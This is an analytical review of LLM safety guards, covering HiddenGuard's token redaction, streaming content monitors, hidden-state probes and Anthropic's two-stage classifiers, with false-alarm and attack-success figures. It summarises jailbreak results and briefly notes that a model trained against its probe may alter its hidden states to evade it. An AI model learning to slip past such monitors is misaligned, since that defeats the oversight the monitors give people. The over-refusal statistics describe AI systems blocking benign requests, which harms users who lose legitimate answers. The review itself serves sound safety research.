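The activator acts as a gate, because the router can redact nothing until the activator's signal passes its threshold. This helps because small error rates add up over a long text. If a router wrongly flags 0.1% of benign tokens and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 tokens is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

Without a gate, the router's error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 tokens to bring the false alarm rate on benign texts down to 1%. A gate that wrongly opens on 1% of benign texts caps that rate at 1%, however poor the router is.

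The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares streaming guards, which check a response while the model is writing it, and counts a text as unsafe if the guard triggers even once. If the service stops the response at that point, the user loses the rest of the answer because of one wrongly flagged token, whereas HiddenGuard would hide only that token.

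A developer can also reduce false alarms without a second module. The streaming guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) flags a response only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. The method in *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) stops a response only after its monitor has flagged $k$ tokens anywhere in it. The table applies these rules to the same router, again assuming independent errors.

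| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in 1,000 benign tokens |
|---|---|
| Any flagged token | 63% |
| Any flagged token, if a gate that opens on 1% of benign texts is open | 0.6% |
| Two flagged tokens in a row | 0.1% |
| Four flagged tokens anywhere | 1.9% |

Errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, because those tokens share most of their context. When errors cluster, the first figure is too high and the third is too low. The gate and the router may also fail on the same texts, which would bring the second figure closer to 1%.

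All these rules reduce false alarms but miss some harmful text. When Li, Sheng and colleagues raised $k$ from 1 to 10, precision (the share of flagged responses that were harmful) rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, but recall (the share of harmful responses that the monitor flagged) fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. With a gate, any harmful text that the activator misses reaches the user unredacted.

### What HiddenGuard achieved

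The router's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, depends on whether a successful redaction must cover every token of a harmful passage (the strict criterion) or only 90% of them (the looser one). The ASR column gives the range over plain requests and four kinds of attack. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Model | Activator accuracy (%) | Router F1, strict | Router F1, 90% | ASR (%) | MMLU-Pro |
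|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 99.97 | 0.879 | 0.907 | 10.2–37.3 → 1.1–4.1 | 19.2 → 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99.99 | 0.860 | 0.901 | 11.6–40.0 → 0.9–6.8 | 41.0 → 39.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 99.98 | 0.849 | 0.963 | 60.1–82.7 → 2.1–15.2 | 30.9 → 30.2 |

The strict F1 that Mei and colleagues report for Mistral must be a mistake. It is lower than both the precision (0.9296) and the recall (0.8687) they report, which is impossible for a harmonic mean. These figures give an F1 of 0.898, which would make Mistral the best of the three models under both criteria.

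Mei and colleagues set the looser criterion at 90% because volunteers agreed that a passage was harmless enough once the system had hidden that much of it. But the remaining 10% of a recipe could include the name of the key ingredient, so meeting this criterion doesn't guarantee that a passage is harmless.

The activator's near-perfect accuracy is little evidence of how it affects benign users. Mei and colleagues count the activator as successful if it triggers within the first 10% of a text's harmful tokens, so one that was always on would score 100%. They don't report how often it triggers on benign text, which determines how well the gate works. The accuracy also can't be a share of the 999 harmful test texts, because a single miss would lower it to 99.90%.

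The reduction in attack success is large, and the 200 test behaviours were among the hardest in HarmBench. Oddly, though, plain harmful requests succeeded 15.2% of the time on Mistral, more often than any of the disguised ones (2.1% to 6.4%).

MMLU-Pro scores give an indirect measure of false alarms. HiddenGuard doesn't change the model's weights and keeps the original tokens in its context, so it should be able to lower the score only by hiding part of a correct answer. If that explains the whole 1.4-point drop on Llama-3, HiddenGuard spoiled about 3.4% of the answers the model would have got right, though random variation may account for some of the drop. MT-Bench scores fell by 0.1 or 0.2 points on each model. Mei and colleagues report no over-refusal test, and XSTest could not have served as an independent one because it was in their training data.

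### What removing the parts shows

In an ablation, Mei and colleagues removed each module, or apparently replaced it with a plain MLP. They don't name the model.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| MLP as activator | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| No activator | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| MLP as router | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| No router | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

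(The F1 for the MLP activator is another slip, since its precision and recall give 0.76.)

Lower precision is expected from a router without a gate, but the drop in recall from 0.87 to 0.67 is strange. The full system redacts a token only if both scores pass their thresholds. Dropping one condition can add redactions but never remove them, so recall should stay the same or rise. Either the thresholds or the router itself must have changed as well, perhaps because the router normally takes the activator's output as an input. The ablation therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

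It also doesn't test the claim that one module can't do both jobs. Removing half of a system shows that the half was useful, but it doesn't show that a single module trained on both kinds of label, with the same total size, would have done worse.

Two plots of hidden states don't supply the missing evidence. Benign and harmful tokens overlap in the activator's plot, but the activator wasn't trained to separate tokens. The router's plot has two clear clusters, but its tokens are unlabeled, so the clusters may not correspond to safe and unsafe.

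### Theorems 2 and 3

Mei and colleagues also offer two theorems in favour of their design. Theorem 2 states that HiddenGuard's output preserves at least as much information about the benign tokens as the output of a model trained to refuse, apart from a negligible amount $\epsilon$:

$$I(S_{\text{benign}};\,O_{\text{HiddenGuard}}) \ge I(S_{\text{benign}};\,O_{\text{global}}) - \epsilon$$

The proof assumes that the system redacts only harmful tokens, and that doing so disturbs the information about benign ones by at most $\epsilon$. These assumptions rule out false alarms, which are the main way HiddenGuard could lose benign information. The proof also uses the rule that processing an output can't add information to it. If HiddenGuard's output were a processed version of the other model's output, this rule would give the opposite inequality.

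Under Theorem 3, if the router classifies every token perfectly, no other strategy can improve safety without making answers less useful, or make answers more useful without reducing safety. No proof follows, and the theorem is false unless redaction is the only strategy allowed. Suppose someone asks how to clear a drain, and the model recommends a mixture that gives off toxic gas. A perfect router would hide the names of the chemicals, but another system could recommend a safe product instead, which would be just as safe and more useful.

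### Training one model on both kinds of label

Li, Sheng and colleagues come closest to a direct test of the supposed conflict. Their Streaming Content Monitor takes a Qwen2.5 model and adds two small output layers, called heads. One scores every token, and the other scores the whole response from the last token's hidden state. Both train the same underlying model, with the loss

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{token}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{text}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}.$$

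The last term ties the two levels together. If $c_{\text{text}}$ is the whole-response score and $c_{\max}$ the highest token score, then

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\big(1 - c_{\text{text}} + c_{\text{text}}\,c_{\max}\big).$$

A response that scores 0.9 as a whole but has no token above 0.2 incurs a loss of 1.27. If one token scores 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. But when the whole response scores zero, the loss is zero however many tokens the model flags, so this loss term does little to prevent false alarms on benign text.

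Li, Sheng and colleagues compared the monitor with models trained only on whole-response labels. The table shows, in percent, macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign responses. In the last two columns, the model classifies the response as it grows.

| Model | Text labels only, complete response | Text labels only, growing response | Both kinds of label, growing response |
|---|---|---|---|
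| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

On the two smaller models, the monitor came within 0.3 points of a model trained only on the text-level task and given the complete response. It also stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. The 7B model's score of 92.8 is suspiciously low, since both smaller models did better. The monitor's advantage at that size may only reflect a poor training run.

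Training on text labels alone worked badly on responses that were still being generated. The 7B version wrongly flagged 37% of benign responses, even though it flagged a response only if ten tokens scored above 0.9. The monitor wrongly flagged 2.3%. *Kelp* (2025), which describes another streaming guard, explains why this can happen. A model trained only at the last token learns to classify a response correctly at its end, but nothing constrains its earlier scores. *Kelp* adds a loss that pushes the first tokens' scores towards benign and the last ones towards the response's label. The remedy for poor token scores is therefore to train those scores too, which doesn't require a separate module.

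Varying $\alpha$ gave a similar result. With $\alpha$ at zero, the monitor raised frequent false alarms, and values between about 0.2 and 0.6 worked much better. Removing the logic term lowered macro F1 by 0.9, 5.4 and 1.3 points on the three models. If the two objectives were in serious conflict, tying them together should have lowered performance. However, all these scores measure decisions about whole responses, so accuracy on single tokens could have fallen without affecting them.

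*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured classification of both whole texts and single tokens. It trains one small network on a chat model's last-layer hidden states, with losses for the prompt, the response and every token. Each token starts with its sentence's label, which training gradually corrects according to whether the token's hidden state is more like a typical safe or unsafe one. The full method on Gemma 2 9B averaged an F1 of 79.3 on prompts, compared with 76.7 for a classifier that used only the last token's state. Adding a token-level objective evidently didn't ruin text-level classification.

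A version trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached an F1 of 84.7 on single tokens, but the test was small and fairly easy. It had 2,694 tokens from 30 conversations, and 65% of the tokens were unsafe, so labeling every token unsafe would have given an F1 of 78.6.

Qwen3Guard's streaming version also has two heads on a shared model, one for the user's prompt and one for each token of the response. Its average F1 on English responses was 2 to 3 points lower than that of the ordinary version, which reads the complete response before classifying it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* attributes the loss to partial context. That can't be the whole explanation, because average F1 on prompts also fell, by 0.2 to 1.8 points, although the prompt head reads the complete prompt. Sharing a model with the token-level task might have caused some of this loss, and so might switching from a model that generates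 its verdict as text to one with a classification head.

These systems have an easier token-level task than HiddenGuard. In Qwen3Guard's training data and ShieldHead's test, every token after the first unsafe one counts as unsafe, so the token-level task is to judge repeatedly whether the text so far is harmful. HiddenGuard has to decide whether to hide each word, and a harmless word in a harmful text needs a different label from the text as a whole. The labels of Li, Sheng and colleagues fall between these two approaches, since they mark the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences.

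Older language research outside safety suggests that the harder combination, classifying both sentences and tokens, is also possible. *Jointly Learning to Label Sentences and Tokens* (Rei and Søgaard, 2018) trains one model at both levels, using attention to combine token predictions into a sentence prediction, and reports substantial improvements on both tasks. *Seeing Both the Forest and the Trees* (2020) sets up a similar test, with labels for all, some or none of the words.

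None of these experiments compares one shared module with two separate ones of the same total size on HiddenGuard's task. HiddenGuard's existing data would be enough to run this test. One version would have two heads on a shared router, and the other would keep the activator and router separate. The test would measure each version's errors on harmful passages, on the harmless words around them and on entirely benign texts. Measuring the angle between the two objectives' gradients during training would show whether the objectives conflict.

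### Separating the guard from the chat model

*LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) separates moderation from the chat model's ordinary work. It attaches LoRA adapters to the model's attention layers and trains them, together with a new output layer, to detect harmful content. The adapters are switched on for moderation and off for chat, which leaves the original chat model exactly as it was, so its answers can't get worse. They add only 3 to 10 million parameters, while a separate guard model has billions. But because the adapters change the hidden states, the guard can't reuse those from the chat model and has to process the text again.

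The guard uses the same features for two tasks. One head decides whether a text is safe, and others assign it to 14 categories of harm. The loss weights the two tasks equally. On BeaverTails, the dataset it was trained on, the version built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.68 for Llama Guard 3 8B. The category heads were mostly less accurate than the safe-or-unsafe head. Elesedy and colleagues take this as a sign that a dedicated safe-or-unsafe head is useful, but they don't test the guard without one.

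The guard flagged 15% of the safe texts in BeaverTails, compared with 3% for Llama Guard 3 8B. On a set of OpenAI prompts that the guard had not been trained on, it flagged 51% of the safe ones, compared with 17% for Llama Guard. These are medians of three training runs, and on the OpenAI prompts the runs differed by as much as 29 points. Elesedy and colleagues suspect that the training data caused the false alarms, because BeaverTails has a low threshold for labelling a text unsafe. Switching off the adapters would not help a user whose harmless prompt the guard had already blocked.

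## Does reading hidden states without changing them avoid the damage?

Reading hidden states without changing them avoids most of the damage. Because a probe changes nothing in the model, it can harm a benign user only through a false alarm. Good systems raise very few false alarms on ordinary traffic but noticeably more on benign requests that resemble harmful ones. The harm from each false alarm depends on whether the system then refuses, runs a second classifier or passes the request to another model.

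### From token scores to a decision

The simplest probe is linear. It gives each token a score $s_t = w\cdot h_t + b$, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until harmful text tends to score above zero and benign text below. A neural probe first passes $h_t$ through one or more small layers, so it can learn a curved boundary. Both kinds produce one score per token, and the system has to turn these into a single decision. For a text of $T$ tokens, four common rules are:

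- **Mean:** the average score, $\frac1T\sum_t s_t$.
- **Last token:** the final score, $s_T$.
- **Rolling window:** the highest average over any $W$ consecutive tokens, $\max_i \frac1W\sum_{t=i}^{i+W-1}s_t$.
- **Attention:** a weighted average, $\sum_t a_t s_t$, whose weights $a_t = e^{q\cdot h_t}/\sum_k e^{q\cdot h_k}$ depend on a learned vector $q$.

Suppose a text contains one harmful passage of 16 tokens, each scoring 5, and every other token, including the last, scores −1. Let $W = 16$, and let attention give each harmful token 50 times the weight of a harmless one.

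| Length of text | Mean | Last token | Rolling window | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.92 | −1 | 5 | 4.76 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.90 | −1 | 5 | 1.69 |
| 100,000 tokens | −1.00 | −1 | 5 | −0.95 |

Harmless text dilutes the mean quickly and the attention score more slowly. It doesn't dilute the rolling score, but a long harmless text contains many windows, any of which can trigger a false alarm.

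### Probes against RR at the same refusal rate

Zou and colleagues trained a linear probe and a neural probe on the same data as RR. The probes read layer 16 of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They set the thresholds so that each probe caused about as many refusals on WildChat as RR did, then compared attack success rates (in percent).

| Test | Llama, linear | Llama, neural | Llama, RR | Mistral, linear | Mistral, neural | Mistral, RR |
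|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat refusals | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| ASR, no attack | 6.6 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 4.9 |
| ASR, handwritten attacks | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| ASR, TAP-T | 8.3 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 17.5 |
| ASR, GCG | 11.6 | 9.1 | 2.5 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 11.2 |
| ASR, input embedding | 16.8 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 16.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Average ASR | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 |

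(TAP-T reuses prompts that an automated search found on other models. The input embedding attack changes the vectors that enter the model directly, which a user of a chat service can't do.)

Without protection, the average ASR was 32.6% on Llama and 80.6% on Mistral, so even the linear probe stopped most attacks. RR still did better on average on both models. Its true lead may be larger, because the attackers didn't know about the probe and so didn't try to evade it.

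However, the probes stopped a response at the first flagged token, which requires a high threshold to avoid false alarms. Averaging scores over a window of tokens would allow a lower threshold, which might have narrowed the gap.

The comparison also barely tests benign requests that resemble harmful ones, because Zou and colleagues compared refusals only on WildChat, which contains few such requests. A probe does have the practical advantage that, if it blocks too many benign requests, the operator can raise its threshold without retraining anything.

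### Probes against classifiers that read text

The alternative to a probe is a text monitor, a separate language model that reads the conversation. In the monitoring half of their paper, Guan and colleagues compared four linear-style probes, each using one of the four rules above, with two text monitors. The probes read layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. One text monitor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the same 20,000 labelled responses used to train the probes. The other was the 4-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard, used as released.

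They tested all six on responses that the 32B model had written under two jailbreak attacks. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful response scores higher than a random safe one. The next column gives the false alarm rate on complete responses at a threshold meant to produce 1%. In the two columns after that, the monitor checks the response repeatedly as it is being written. The last column gives the extra computation per conversation, in arithmetic operations.

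| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms at "1%" (%) | Harmful responses caught while growing (%) | False alarms while growing (%) | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 3.9 | 90.8 | 8.1 | 2.3 million |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 2.5 | 61.8 | 14.5 | 10,000 |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 6.8 | 91.3 | 1.7 | 4.5 million |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 3.9 | 82.4 | 4.7 | 9.1 million |
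| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 0.2 | 57.5 | 16.3 | 7.0 trillion |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 2.1 | 94.8 | 5.8 | 3.4 trillion |

The text monitors ranked complete responses slightly better, but Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the rolling probe. The probes add little computation because they use hidden states that the 32B model has to compute anyway.

AUROC was a poor guide to performance on responses still being generated. The last-token and rolling probes had almost the same AUROC, yet the last-token probe missed far more harmful responses and raised more than eight times as many false alarms. Training only on complete responses usually causes this weakness. The fine-tuned text monitor had it too, so the use of hidden states is probably not the cause.

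The false alarm rates are rough estimates. Guan and colleagues set the thresholds for complete responses using only 51 safe examples, so a single false alarm is 2%. If they placed the "1%" threshold just above the highest safe score, the expected false alarm rate on new responses of the same kind is 1/52, or 1.9%, and a rate of 3.9% or more would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The mean probe's "5%" threshold gave a rate of 19.0%, which is hard to explain by chance alone. The rolling probe's 1.7% rate on growing responses comes from three false alarms on 172 safe responses.

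All the safe responses in this test were also answers to attacks, and many were probably refusals. Blocking a refusal harms nobody, so these rates don't directly measure the harm to benign users. If the 1.7% rate also held on a service where one response in 1,000 is harmful, the rolling probe would wrongly flag about 19 responses for every harmful one it caught.

### Blocking on an alarm

Guan and colleagues then used the rolling probe as a safeguard for other models. They ran each finished response through the 32B model and replaced it with a fixed refusal if the probe flagged it. The most useful test involved the Qwen2.5-14B model that had lost most of its DPO safety training after harmless fine-tuning. Blocking reduced its average ASR over the two attacks from 0.500 to 0.042, while over-refusal on XSTest rose from 0.108 to 0.124. That increase is four more refusals on 250 prompts, or 1.8%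 of the prompts the model had answered before.

Asking the model to rewrite a flagged answer safely, instead of replacing it with a refusal, gave the same ASR and slightly less over-refusal (0.120). Blocking reduced the ASR of the version with flow-based steering from 0.639 to 0.056 and raised its over-refusal from 0.116 to 0.128.

These drawbacks are small compared with the large gain, but a text monitor can work just as well. On a DPO version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rolling probe and Qwen3Guard both cut the AIM attack's success rate from 0.185 to 0.022, and neither increased over-refusal. The probe didn't save compute here either, because a separate 32B model had to process every response.

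Reading another model's text also made the probes less accurate. On responses from a Qwen3-4B reasoning model, AUROC fell to 0.887 for the rolling probe, 0.784 for the mean probe and 0.722 for the attention probe, compared with 0.916 for Qwen3Guard.

### When the inputs change

A production system receives many inputs unlike its training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using probes that read the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and short conversations, then tested them on several kinds of new input, including prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens.

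They set the thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on benign cybersecurity questions 2. Such a question might ask how the attackers behind the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw. These weights allow more false alarms on such benign neighbours in exchange for fewer on ordinary requests.

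The table shows error rates in percent. The moving-average probe is a linear probe that averages recent token scores and takes the highest average. The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and takes the highest one. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the same prompts using written instructions.

| Classifier | False alarms: ordinary short prompts | False alarms: benign cyber questions | False alarms: benign cyber conversations | False alarms: ordinary long prompts | Missed: long attacks | Missed: multi-turn attacks | Missed: attacks rewritten as stories |
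|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0 | 16.8 | 75.4 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 10.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Rolling attention | 0.7 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 19.7 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

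The results on long prompts fit the toy example. The mean and attention probes missed nearly all long attacks because harmless text diluted the harmful part. The moving-average probe caught them but raised false alarms on 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and three quarters of the benign cybersecurity conversations. A variant that used the highest score of any single token missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

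Rolling attention gave a much better balance. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. Design mattered far more than luck in training. Changing the design reduced the overall test error by up to 13 times as much as picking the best of 100 random starting points usually did.

Even the rolling attention probe wrongly flagged benign cybersecurity questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary short prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text, did worse on these questions than the probe, so the difficulty isn't peculiar to hidden states. (The figures for conversations are less certain, because they seem to come from only 61 examples.)

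Kramár and colleagues got the best results by combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies the clear cases, and Flash handles the uncertain ones. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, the combination had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. A cheaper setting still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini, but the published error rates come from test sets, not live traffic.

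### Anthropic's two-stage system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which used separate language models to screen inputs and outputs. The system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai and increased compute use by 23.7%. Its successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), first screens every conversation with a linear probe that reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses.

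The training objective tackles a problem with streaming. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them later turns harmful. The labels apply to whole conversations, so an ordinary loss pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the token scores over a window of 16 tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$, and weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe considers it:

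$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the conversation's label, BCE is the standard loss for binary classification, $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and $\tau$ is 1. Suppose three positions have scores of −3, −3 and 3. If the conversation is harmful, the loss is 0.06, compared with 2.05 if all positions counted equally, so there is almost no penalty for scoring the early text as harmless. If the conversation is benign, the loss is 3.03 instead of 1.05, so a confident false alarm adds about three times as much loss. On a fixed set of about 7,000 attempted attacks, the window and the weights each lowered the ASR, and using both lowered it most.

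Cunningham and colleagues compared four complete systems. The vulnerability rate counts serious successful attacks per thousand attempts by human testers.

| System | Relative computing cost | Vulnerability rate | Refusals on live traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
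| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

The final system ran on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026, in a trial that recorded its decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have caused about 110 times as many refusals.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. However, the table lists 0.073% for a version of the older design, which would make the drop about 32%. The two-stage system without a probe refused less often than the one with a probe, at 0.036%, so the clear benefit of adding the probe was less computation. The evidence that it improved security is thin, because testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000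 attempts, when about 1.7 would be expected at the rate for the system without a probe.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is still very low, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. But the refusals could be concentrated in a few subjects. If 1% of traffic concerned biology and chemistry and all the refusals fell there, the system would refuse 5% of those requests. This is a realistic worry, since Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did at the same refusal rate on WildChat.

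It is also unclear how well a probe withstands attackers who know about it. Anthropic argues that internal states are much harder to manipulate than outputs, while Zou and colleagues expected attacks to defeat probes easily. The human testers attacked Anthropic's whole system, so their results don't show how robust the probe is by itself. Training a model against its own probe can make the probe less reliable, because the model may learn to change its hidden states without changing its behaviour.

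### What happens after the alarm

With escalation, users don't see most of a probe's false alarms. A flagged request can also go to a less capable model. Anthropic took this approach when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, passing flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 0.05%, which counts single requests. It also covers the safeguards as a whole, not a probe alone.

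The effect on benign scientific questions could be severe. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when independent testers encountered the safeguards. The loss was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of tasks were diverted. If the two groups of tasks were equally hard, diversion lowered the overall pass rate by only 0.8 percentage points, whereas refusing the same tasks would have lowered it by about 3.5.

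Many of these false alarms came from a deliberate choice of threshold. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so its classifiers block more benign requests near the boundary in return for greater confidence of catching harmful ones. For biology, Anthropic began with a very broad classifier to release the model sooner, then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more benign uses. The system card for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic still expected the new model's cybersecurity classifiers to block some benign requests and to trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5.
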